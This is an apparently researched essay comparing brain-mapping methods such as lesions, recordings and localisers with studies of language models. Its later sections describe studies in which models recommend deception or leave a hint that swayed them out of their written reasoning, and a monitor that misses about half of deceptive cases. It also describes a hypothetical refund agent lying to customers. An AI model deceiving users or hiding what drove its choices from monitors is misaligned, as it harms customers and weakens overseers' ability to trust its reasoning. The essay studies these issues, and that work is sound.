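There are no "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors given that name belong to circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding two numbers, and any program can use them. Perhaps Donkey Kong needs a certain addition as it starts and the other two games don't. A fourth game might need it too, and then the label would no longer fit.

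Neuroscientists especially trust double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A. The chip also produces double dissociations, since disabling one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and disabling another stops only Space Invaders, although neither transistor is specialised for a game. Ventromedial and hippocampal damage have opposite effects on judgments about moral dilemmas, but these effects could likewise arise without either region being specialised for moral judgment.

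The comparison has limits. Jonas and Kording say that a large mammalian brain has far more functional specialisation than the processor, and human lesions destroy whole areas rather than single components. They grant that removing a larger piece of a computer, such as its graphics chip, might roughly separate its functions. But they argue that locating a function is only a first step towards understanding it. Their experiment would have been more informative if they had made the processor repeat a single operation, because they could then have worked out what the lost transistor did.

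Anyone who ablates parts of a language model should expect the same problem. Suppose removing a component makes a model give false answers about refunds. The component might carry a disposition to be honest, or it might only help the model track what each customer is owed. Researchers can tell which by testing the model on many other tasks, including some where honesty doesn't depend on remembering a customer's record.

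### Reward signals almost everywhere

Until recently, neuroscientists mostly recorded from regions they already suspected of being important, which made it easy to find specialised regions and miss everything else. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* by spreading 699 probes over 279 areas of the mouse brain. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on the same task, in which a mouse turned a wheel to move a pattern from the left or right of a screen to the centre. A correct turn earned water, while a mistake led to a burst of noise and a two-second wait.

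The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which were clusters of neurons that the software couldn't separate. Strict checks left 75,708 well-isolated neurons, and the main analyses covered 201 regions. How widely a signal spread depended on what it was about:

- **The picture:** about 0.5% of neurons responded to which side it was on, once the researchers had controlled for the mouse's choice. These were mainly in visual areas, with some in the midbrain and hindbrain.
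- **The choice:** about 4% of neurons distinguished a left turn from a right one in the tenth of a second before the wheel moved. Some of the strongest signals were in the hindbrain, midbrain and cerebellum, with weaker ones across much of the cortex.
- **The movement:** the researchers could estimate the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 regions.
- **The outcome:** they could tell whether the mouse had been right from nearly every region, often almost perfectly.

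The last result may be weaker evidence than it seems that reward signals are everywhere in the brain, because a mouse that gets water also licks it up. Much of the activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues therefore think that movement may explain more of the signal than reward does. They suggest recording the same licks when the mouse is no longer thirsty. This follows the logic of outcome devaluation, the standard test for telling a goal from a habit.

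Experiments on people make it less likely that licking explains everything. In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2011, volunteers played matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors against a computer. Researchers could read wins and losses from nearly every part of the brain, but the players' choices from only a limited set of regions. More recently, 4,306 electrodes in the brains of 39 neurosurgical patients recorded reward-related activity in widespread regions, and the patients' expectations changed this activity.

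Meshulam and colleagues say their data rule out the idea that only a few systems are responsible for a given behaviour. That seems too strong for a study that recorded activity without altering it. They also note that researchers have sometimes silenced a region full of decision signals without much effect on the animal's decisions. The signals may be widespread because many regions have to learn from experience and so need information about outcomes. A signal that a drink has arrived isn't a value in the sense of a lasting disposition. Such signals show that the brain doesn't confine reward information to one region, but they don't show where a preference for fairness is stored.

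### Dopamine and two kinds of learning

Some signals about reward are more specialised. According to a widely held theory, dopamine neurons in the midbrain report a reward prediction error, which is the difference between how well things are going and how well the animal expected them to go:

error = reward + γ × V(new situation) − V(old situation).

As before, V is the estimate of future reward and γ discounts later rewards. If a mouse in a maze expects 8 units of reward, then turns a corner into a place worth 10 after discounting, the error is +2. Dopamine then strengthens connections in the striatum, so the mouse expects more next time. Neuroscientists have also linked expected value to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area damaged in Koenigs's patients.

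For a long time, the natural two-system interpretation was that model-free learning, with its stored scores, belonged to the striatum and dopamine, and model-based planning to the frontal cortex. Researchers can tell the two kinds of learning apart by behaviour. Suppose the left door usually leads to a red room and the right door to a blue one. You take the left door, end up in the blue room by a rare accident, and find money there. A simple model-free learner will favour the left door next time, because choosing it paid off. A model-based learner will switch to the right door, because it usually leads to the blue room.

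*Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) used a multi-step task to show that people's choices reflect both kinds of learning. The striatum's error signals also reflected planning, whereas they would have reflected only stored scores if the two kinds of learning were neatly separated.

Recent work on animals suggests how the two could combine. As an animal approaches a reward it knows about, dopamine often rises steadily. The standard theory has trouble with this, since an animal that already expects the reward shouldn't keep getting good news. A newer theory proposes that planning trains the stored scores:

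error = reward + γ × (mixture of planned and stored values of the new situation) − stored value of the old situation.

Suppose a mouse has just learned there is food at the end of a corridor. Its stored scores are still zero, but planning gives the next three places values of 2, 4 and 8. If stored and planned values are mixed equally, and the discount is ignored, the errors on reaching those places are 1, 2 and 4, so the signal rises. As training continues, the stored scores come to match the planned values and the rise disappears.

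This matches what Guru and colleagues observed in 2020. The rise in dopamine faded with long practice of a route and returned when the experimenters changed which places were rewarded. Krausz and colleagues reported in 2023 that when an animal found a reward at a goal, the rise was larger on its next visit, even if it took a different route. That is hard to explain with separate scores for each step of the first route. The combined theory reproduces these results in simulations, but it doesn't specify how the brain makes its plans or what determines how much it relies on them. Some researchers also think rising dopamine represents expected reward itself rather than an error.

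If the theory is right, the brain has one system that builds up stored scores slowly and another that plans and takes in new information quickly, but the two don't keep separate sets of values. A preference first formed by planning can later become a habit. A researcher who found a preference in the striatum couldn't tell from its location whether it came from repeated reward or from thinking ahead.

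### Where rewards come from

None of these recordings explains why water is rewarding to begin with. Steven Byrnes proposes that the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate rewards to the Learning Subsystem.

Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, defend a version of this division with evidence from new atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into types by the genes they use. Deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of types, although most neurons are in the cortex and cerebellum. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum largely repeat a small set of types.

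Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law,

number of types = c × (number of neurons)^b,

where c is a constant and b is below 1 for learning regions and above 1 for steering regions. To see what this means, take b to be 0.2 for learning regions and 1.2 for steering regions. A learning region with ten times as many neurons would then have about 1.6 times as many types, while a steering region would have about 16 times as many.

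They think the difference reflects what the regions do. A learning algorithm can be general, so evolution can enlarge it by adding copies of the same circuit, but inborn behaviour needs a custom circuit for each job. Even swallowing requires dozens of muscles to contract in the right order, with adjustments for breathing so that food doesn't enter the airway. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error could choke to death, so the genes have to specify the circuit.

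This is good evidence that evolution has built a lot of specific machinery into the hypothalamus and brainstem, but weaker evidence that the machinery is a reward function. A circuit for swallowing needs special cells whether or not it sends a reward to the cortex, so a count of cell types can't separate reflexes from motives. The thalamus also fits awkwardly, because Chen and Macosko list it among the regions with a great variety of cell types but leave it out when they define the Steering Subsystem. The paper is also not fully independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko credit him with the inspiration for the two subsystems and thank him for help during the writing.

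Stimulation experiments give more direct evidence about motives. In rodents, researchers can produce thirst, itch or nausea by activating specific cells in these deep regions. Chen and Macosko also cite unusual cases where electrical stimulation of the human midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. Unlike MacLean, they conclude that "higher" motives such as compassion and curiosity are also inborn drives. A few cases can't establish that every moral emotion is inborn, but they make it hard to treat the hypothalamus as a centre for hunger and thirst alone.

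Even if Byrnes is right about where reward comes from, the resulting value can be somewhere else, or in many places. In the mice that turned wheels for water, cells deep in the brain cause thirst, which makes water rewarding. Signals about the water then appear in nearly every region, and the mice learn which way to turn the wheel, but the thirst cells contain no information about wheels. Similarly, stimulating someone's hypothalamus might make them feel ashamed, but what they are normally ashamed of depends on what they have learned. Two people could have identical inborn circuits, yet one feels ashamed after cheating a customer and the other after failing to cheat one when their friends expected it.

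Chen and Macosko extend their argument to AI by comparing large language models to the learning subsystem alone, because both improve mainly by getting bigger. They suggest that alignment is difficult partly because developers add a reward signal afterwards instead of building in a rich set of drives. This could be useful advice for someone designing a new kind of agent. But the lack of a hypothalamus is weaker evidence about existing models than it seems, because they learn largely by imitating people who have one.

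## How models behave with and without written reasoning

Psychologists who want to stop people deliberating have to hurry or distract them, and can't be sure that it worked. This is easier with language models, because many have a setting that turns written reasoning on or off. The usual comparison maps direct answers to System 1 and written reasoning to System 2. If that is right, turning on written reasoning should change a model's answers in roughly the way that deliberation changes people's. And if a model's values reside in one of the two systems, changing the setting should change what the model favours.

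### The intuitive errors of early models

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave 150 puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem to people and to OpenAI models from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the solver must say how long it takes to fill half the cave. The correct answer is 59 days, but 30 is tempting.

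The earliest models mostly gave answers that made no sense, such as "a lot". Bigger models understood the puzzles well enough to fall for them, and then the errors almost vanished:

| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told not to explain its reasoning | 88% | 10% |

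The last row shows that ChatGPT-4 solved most of the puzzles without written reasoning, so its improvement is not clearly due to System 2, even though it usually wrote its reasoning out. The older GPT-3 model could also learn to answer directly. After it had seen 30 solved puzzles of the bat-and-ball type, its accuracy on new ones rose from 0% to 78%. Telling it to use algebra helped less, raising its accuracy across all the puzzles from 5% to 28%. It often set up the algebra badly and got a new wrong answer.

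In *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025) object that the 150 puzzles were near-copies of three famous ones. ChatGPT can describe the bat-and-ball problem and what psychologists conclude from it, so it may simply have recognised the trick. This is a serious problem for the puzzles, but less so for a second test by Hagendorff and colleagues, whose 50 questions were more varied and contained hidden false assumptions. One question, for example, put Barcelona's Sagrada Família in the wrong place. GPT-3 detected the mistake 18% of the time and ChatGPT-4 88%.

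These models are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the experiment is still a good reason not to assume that an answer given without written reasoning is crude. De Neys found much the same in people, who had often reached the correct answer before they had time to deliberate.

### Two settings of one network

A model uses the same weights to write out its reasoning as it does to answer directly. When it reasons first, it bases its answer on both the question and the reasoning it has written, instead of on the question alone.

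A refund agent therefore has no separate "System 2" weights that someone could edit without touching its "System 1". A person's intuition and deliberation may also share much of their machinery. Psychologists have to argue about how much, whereas anyone with the code for a standard language model can check how much its two "systems" share.

The same weights can produce different behaviour with and without written reasoning, because the reasoning, r, is part of the input. Training could teach the network to be honest when its input contains a page of reasoning and less honest when it doesn't, much as a clerk might be more honest when a colleague is in the room. This would matter a great deal to users, but it would be a difference between two situations and wouldn't show that the network's honesty resides in the written reasoning.

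In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) show how flexible a single network is. They wrote 2,000 questions, each with an intuitive and a deliberate answer. For a question about whether a fasting diet works, the intuitive answer cites the celebrities who follow it, and the deliberate answer raises the question of scientific evidence. They trained copies of two small models to prefer either kind of answer. The copies trained on deliberate answers were better at arithmetic, and those trained on intuitive answers were better at common-sense questions. Across seven mixtures of the two kinds of answer, accuracy changed smoothly, with no point at which one system took over from the other.

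In that study the two kinds of answer were about equally long, so "System 1" meant a style of argument rather than an answer without reasoning. Other writers disagree about which system a language model is. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls language models "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, say that language models can be considered System 1 machines by design because they rely on learned associations. Both descriptions are defensible, which suggests that the labels add little to a description of the model.

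The labels fit some systems better. Roitman's guide covers "decision models", which pick from a list of options without writing any text, and ways of combining them with language models. If a company lets a decision model handle routine refunds and pass the difficult ones to a language model, its software has separate fast and slow parts with different weights. The two parts could have different dispositions, and an engineer could replace one without changing the other.

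### Shopping agents and nudges

The best evidence for the mapping comes from experiments on nudges, which are features of a web page that steer people's choices without removing any options. Psychologists sort nudges into two types. A preselected option is a Type 1 nudge, which supposedly works because people don't bother to change it. A label saying that other customers like a product is a Type 2 nudge, which supposedly works only if people read and consider it. So deliberation should weaken Type 1 nudges and strengthen Type 2 nudges.

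*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested how nudges affect 3,600 AI agents shopping in a simulated online grocery. The agents ran on six models, a larger and a smaller one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with written reasoning either off or set to high. Each agent bought one of two products in six categories. Some agents saw a plain page, some saw a page with one product already selected, and some saw a label giving one product the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers swapped which product was the target of the nudge, so an agent that saw the plain page should pick the target half the time.

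Two months later, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (*Nudging Decision Models*, 2026) ran almost the same experiment on three decision models (Jev, Decision-1 and d1). Decision models are far faster and cheaper than language models, and their developers sometimes call them "System One models". The table shows how often each kind of agent picked the target.

| | No nudge | Preselected product | Satisfaction label |
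|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, reasoning off | about 50% | 92% | 96% |
| Language models, high reasoning | about 50% | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 47–49% | 97.5–99.9% | 75–96% |

Reasoning roughly halved the odds of keeping the preselected product and multiplied the odds of following the label by 1.7, both changes in the direction that dual-process theory predicts. The decision models also followed the preselected option more than the label, as the theory predicts for System 1.

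The first and last rows fit the dual-process account less well. Even with written reasoning off, the language models followed the label more often than the preselection, whereas they should have behaved like decision models if only System 1 remained. And if the label worked only through reflection, it shouldn't have swayed 96% of agents that wrote no reflections. The difference between decision models and language models must therefore also have another cause, perhaps their training. Kaltenpoth and colleagues warn against a direct comparison because the software and task wording differed slightly.

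The effect of reasoning also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is no more often than chance. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the label mainly in the smaller models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, where it rose from 91% to 99%. Some Claude agents were already at 100% in at least one condition, so reasoning couldn't raise their rates there.

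People don't show the pattern very clearly. In the human experiment that Halimeh and colleagues adapted, people who enjoy thinking hard were only slightly less likely than others to keep a preselected product, and the difference wasn't consistent. But comparing these groups is a weaker test than turning deliberation on.

These changes in choices don't by themselves show a change in values. The user had asked the agent to choose its preferred products for a meal with friends. High customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to prefer one milk to another, so an agent that follows the label more often after reasoning may be pursuing the same aim and using the information better. Favoring a preselected product is a clearer case of bias, because preselection gives no information about the product.

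### Stereotypes in word networks

Dual-process theories also predict that stereotypes come from quick associations and that deliberation holds them in check. Abramski and colleagues tested a version of this prediction by comparing networks of words. For System 1, they linked each word to the words it brings to mind, such as "doctor" to "sick" and "hospital". For System 2, they built one network from dictionary definitions and another from categories, in which a doctor is a kind of medical professional. They simulated how strongly the idea of a man or a woman activates 172 words that people associate with one gender.

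In the human networks, definitions and categories carried weaker stereotypes than free associations did, across all four topics examined. The networks from two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed no consistent pattern. For example, Llama's definitions linked men more strongly to stereotypically male traits but less strongly to stereotypically male professions.

The human data are a weak point in this comparison because thousands of volunteers supplied the free associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference work. Their weaker stereotypes may partly reflect how lexicographers write rather than how ordinary people think when they deliberate. The models supplied all their own material. The study counts against the idea that models store two human-like kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show how written reasoning would affect their stereotypes,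 because it never switched reasoning on or off.

### Do moral choices change?

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios with reasoning off and on, keeping each model's weights the same. The scenarios included runaway-train dilemmas, questions about loyalty and fairness, and current issues such as autonomous weapons. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and then named the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism or deontology. Madur repeated each scenario three times in each setting and compared the majority answers.

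| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Named theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Some of the differences in the table are ordinary variation. Even within one setting, a model's three verdicts on a scenario disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the theory it named varied in 4 to 22. Reasoning changed few verdicts, so its true effect could be even smaller than the table suggests. In every model, the theory changed more often than the verdict, so the theory is a poor guide to what the model will choose.

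Reasoning seemed to make some models more even-handed. Ten of the cases came in three versions that differed only in details like a person's nationality or religion. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's verdict depended on the version in three of the ten cases; with reasoning, it did so in only one. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two cases to one. No model got worse, though these numbers are very small.

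The study may understate how much effect reasoning can have. Claude's 33 tokens are only a sentence or two, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. The classic dilemmas and their usual answers were also almost certainly in the models' training data.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found a more consistent effect on honesty. It tested models on dilemmas in which telling the truth means giving something up. In one, your manager praises you for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either the honest or the deceptive option, immediately or after writing up to 64 sentences of reasoning.

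The models already favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. Reasoning made models from several families more honest, and longer reasoning generally helped more. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which people were more honest under time pressure. If System 1 is the honest part of a person and written reasoning is a model's System 2, the analogy wrongly predicts that reasoning would make these models less honest.

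Their explanation is that honesty is the models' stable default. Rewording the dilemma, generating the answer again or adding random noise to the activations flipped deceptive recommendations much more often than honest ones. On this view, reasoning gives the model more chances to return to an honest answer, regardless of what the reasoning contains. Part of the asymmetry would appear in any model that usually chooses the honest option. If a model chose the honest option at random 80% of the time, generating the answers again would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones.

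Another test is harder to explain that way. In Gemma 3 12B, the researchers moved gradually from the activations behind one recommendation to those behind another of the same kind. The model kept its answer along all 192 paths between honest recommendations, but stopped giving it at some point on 31 of the 192 paths between deceptive ones. In a smaller Qwen model, this difference appeared only after the researchers added noise.

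The models were giving advice about imaginary situations, and they may behave differently as agents. But if Yuan and colleagues are right, the disposition to be honest is a property of the whole network, and written reasoning makes that disposition more likely to prevail.

### Does the written reasoning make the choice?

Yuan and colleagues also asked another model to read Gemma's reasoning, with any announcement of the decision cut off, and predict what Gemma would recommend. Its predictions were correct in about 97% of cases where Gemma recommended honesty, but only about 53% of cases where Gemma recommended deception. They conclude that the reasoning text is an unreliable guide to the decision.

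When the reader predicted deception, it was right about 95% of the time. Half of the sample was deceptive, so out of 200 pieces of reasoning it would flag about 53 of the 100 deceptive ones and 3 of the 100 honest ones. The danger is in the 47 deceptive ones it would miss, where the reasoning read like a balanced list of pros and cons and the model then recommended deceiving someone.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning cites the hint as an influence. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

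*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve models whose weights are public. The rate at which their reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. So the low figures for two models in 2025 don't establish that written reasoning is always this unreliable. The rate also varied with the type of hint. When a user's suggestion changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it only 53.9% of the time. A tendency to agree with users holds across many situations, and here it often affected the answer without appearing in the text.

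A model's answer to the user is even less complete than its written reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't, and in 11.8% neither did. These counts rely on keywords, so they can include cases where the model mentioned the hint only to dismiss it. Young also found that three methods of classifying the same cases gave admission rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

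Written reasoning can affect a model's answer even when it omits a hint that influenced the model. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a hint might slightly bias many steps without the model mentioning it. The text would then be part of how the hint worked, even though it gave a misleading account of why the model chose its answer. The paper suggests regenerating the reasoning from different points to see where the answer shifts.

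Researchers can directly test whether written reasoning influences a model's answer by changing that reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting sentences into models' reasoning, such as a resolution to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. It reports that the inserted reasoning affected the answers and that the models didn't disclose this. Earlier, Tamera Lanham and colleagues had cut short Claude models' reasoning or added mistakes to it. Young reports that the effect on the answer varied substantially from task to task.

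Evidence also suggests that models make some choices before they begin reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether models would call an outside tool. A probe could predict the choice with high confidence from activations before the reasoning, in some cases before its first token. Adding a direction to the activations reversed between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new choice.

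The 79% is strong evidence that an early internal state can settle a choice that the text later appears to make, but the 7% suggests that it often doesn't. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied models that can decline to act, found that the decision became readable only late in the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) shows how a probe can mislead. In several tests, a probe that seemed to read the final answer midway through the reasoning was much better at predicting the next option the model would mention, though in another test it predicted the final answer better. Esakkiraja and colleagues avoid part of this problem by altering the activations as well as reading them.

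Whether written reasoning determines a model's choice probably depends on how much the model needs it. Before the shopping experiment, Halimeh and colleagues asked their six models to count the letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with reasoning on, and most of the gain came from invented words, which the models couldn't have memorised. A model can do some reasoning in a single pass without writing it down, but for a long calculation it has to write out intermediate results. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI have argued that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring models even if it doesn't perfectly match what happens inside them.

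That is a good reply for hard tasks, but a choice between honesty and profit can be easy to compute. A refund agent can decide whether to lie to a customer before it writes a page of reasoning about the policy. Planning to cheat hundreds of customers without contradicting the company's records would be harder, so someone reading the agent's reasoning would have a better chance of catching it.

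## Recording and ablation studies that find brain-like parts in models

A refund agent's behaviour can't show whether its model has separate parts for reading the policy, doing the arithmetic and understanding the customer, because the same parts could do all three. Some researchers have therefore looked for such parts directly, using a method neuroscientists developed to map people's brains. Their results are the best evidence so far that language models contain something like brain regions, although the parts they found are for skills, not values.

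### Localisers

To find someone's language network, neuroscientists scan the person's brain while they read sentences and lists of made-up words, then look for areas that respond more to the sentences. This excludes areas that respond to any letters on a screen. Neuroscientists call this kind of contrast a localiser. They use others to find the network that becomes more active as problems get harder, and the network for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

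AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used the language localiser on models in *The LLM Language Network*. They fed in 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve words long, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. They counted each number in a token's stream at each layer as a unit, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per stream has 131,072 units. They tested how reliably each unit was more active for sentences than for non-words, and took the top 1% as the model's language network.

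Ablating those units made all ten models in the experiment much worse at language tests. Mistral-7B normally continues "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", and it still did so after the researchers ablated 1% of its units at random. Without its language units, it wrote "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Like the human language network, the units responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues applied a similar method to 67 features of English grammar in seven models and reported their result in the title of their paper, *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*.

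The same approach worked much less well for other skills. AlKhamissi's group found specialised units for difficult reasoning in only three of the ten models, and for social reasoning in only four.

In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) then searched more thoroughly for units involved in maths and theory of mind, using eleven language models and five models that also handle images. Their maths localiser compared hard sums with easy ones. Their theory-of-mind localiser compared ten stories about a person with an outdated belief to ten about an outdated photograph. Both kinds of story involve information that is no longer true, but only the first requires thinking about a mind.

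Ablating the most responsive 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than ablating random ones. On one set of maths problems, ablating the least active units did the most damage. The units from the maths localiser mattered more for theory-of-mind tests than the units from the theory-of-mind localiser did. In a patient study, this pattern would give a neurologist no reason to call the units from the theory-of-mind localiser a theory-of-mind network.

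The method may have caused these failures. A localiser selects units by their activity, and Tiwari and colleagues' work on a truth probe showed that activity can correlate with something while contributing little to the answer. Ten stories of each kind is also very few, and a model may respond to accidental differences between them.

### A larger test of theory of mind

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had GPT-5 write 1,400 new items based on materials from earlier brain-imaging experiments. In one item, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model being tested must predict where Tom will look first. In a control item, the model must give a bus's departure time according to an out-of-date printed schedule. Other sets covered economic games, moral responsibility, and ironic or deceitful remarks.

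One study tested whether models use the same mechanisms to understand minds and implied meanings, as people seem to. Ablating the theory-of-mind units in 20 models made both abilities worse but didn't credibly lower scores on tests of grammar and basic inference.

That is evidence of some shared social machinery, but the effect was not very specific. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the ablation lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25, only 0.06 more than ablating the same number of unresponsive units. Ablating the units identified by each of eight localisers did more damage than the control in only three cases, one of them marginally. Those three localisers used stories about beliefs or economic games. Ablating the units identified by the moral responsibility localiser did not do more damage than its control, but the researchers measured the effect on theory of mind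 and implied meaning, not moral choices.

Ablating the same units hurt the models' ability to track where objects are about as much as it hurt theory of mind. This makes sense because working out where a character will look for his keys requires remembering where they were. Some of the "social" units may just help the model follow a story.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, produced much stronger results by choosing neurons for their estimated effect on the answer instead of their activity. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain:

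- **language**, such as making a verb agree with its subject (8 tasks);
- **formal reasoning**, which covers arithmetic, logic and computer code (20 tasks);
- **physical reasoning**, such as predicting whether an object will float (9 tasks);
- **social reasoning**, such as inferring how someone feels (9 tasks).

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer. For example, "86 + 15 =" becomes "86 + 16 =", or Ali wins a competition in one version and loses it in the other.

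For each pair, the researchers ran both versions through the model and used a method called attribution patching to give every neuron in the MLPs a score:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × (sensitivity of the answer to that neuron).

The sensitivity is how much the model's preference for the right answer would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "The keys on the table" and 1 after "The key on the table". If the sensitivity is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron whose activation differs just as much between the two prompts but doesn't affect the choice between "are" and "is" scores zero. The score takes little compute and estimates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation for the one from the other prompt.

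The researchers then added up the scores for each task and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. They did this in six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion weights each.

Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains. The percentage is the number of neurons on both tasks' lists divided by the number on either list. If each list had 2,000 neurons, two tasks from the same domain would share about 457, and two from different domains about 117. A computer sorting the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps came close to recovering the four domains.

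These domains still share some neurons. Two random lists of 2,000 from a network of two million neurons would have only about two in common, so even unrelated tasks share far more neurons than chance would predict. The separation also depends on looking only at the most important neurons. With the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them.

### What the ablations did

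To check that the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and altered them while the model did a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the new problem, rather than setting it to zero. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they weren't.

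| Source of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning heavily influences the average of 25.9 points because it has 20 of the tasks and so about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average would be about 19. Social reasoning, the domain closest to values, has the weakest result, and its difference between the two columns was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

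The falls are also large partly because the altered neurons carry information that favours the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average activations instead reduced the fall within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the fall within social reasoning from 5.6 to 1.9. Performance still fell more on tasks in the same domain than on tasks in other domains.

Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons only reflect vocabulary, since physical problems mention objects and social problems mention people. They sorted the tasks by similarity of wording, using four measures, and the best one matched the domains about half as well as the neurons did. They also repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model that can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not distinguish the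 three kinds of reasoning.

The GPT-2 comparison is less conclusive than it looks because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so it largely missed the difference that the method depends on. It may also represent meanings more crudely than the large models do. The comparison does show that the prompts don't produce four groups in every network, and together with the wording test, it makes it unlikely that vocabulary alone explains the groups.

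The brain-region metaphor works quite well for these skills, because the parts exist and knowing which domain a task belongs to helps predict what an ablation will damage. In one demonstration of a double dissociation, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B what would happen to a rubber band left in a hot car. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right in bad grammar, while removing its physical-reasoning neurons led it to write fluent sentences with the wrong conclusions.

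### Sets of neurons without a region

Han's four groups of neurons don't occupy separate regions of the network. Most of the important neurons for all four domains are in the same middle and later layers, and only language has many in the early layers. Removing a block of layers would therefore damage several domains at once. A neuron's position within a layer matters even less, because shuffling the neurons in an MLP, along with their connections, wouldn't change the model's answers.

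A model can have real regions if engineers build them in. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) assigned the units of an existing model to positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. They then trained it further with a penalty whenever neighbouring units responded differently. Clusters formed for faces, voices and language, although the training used no brain data and no labels for these categories.

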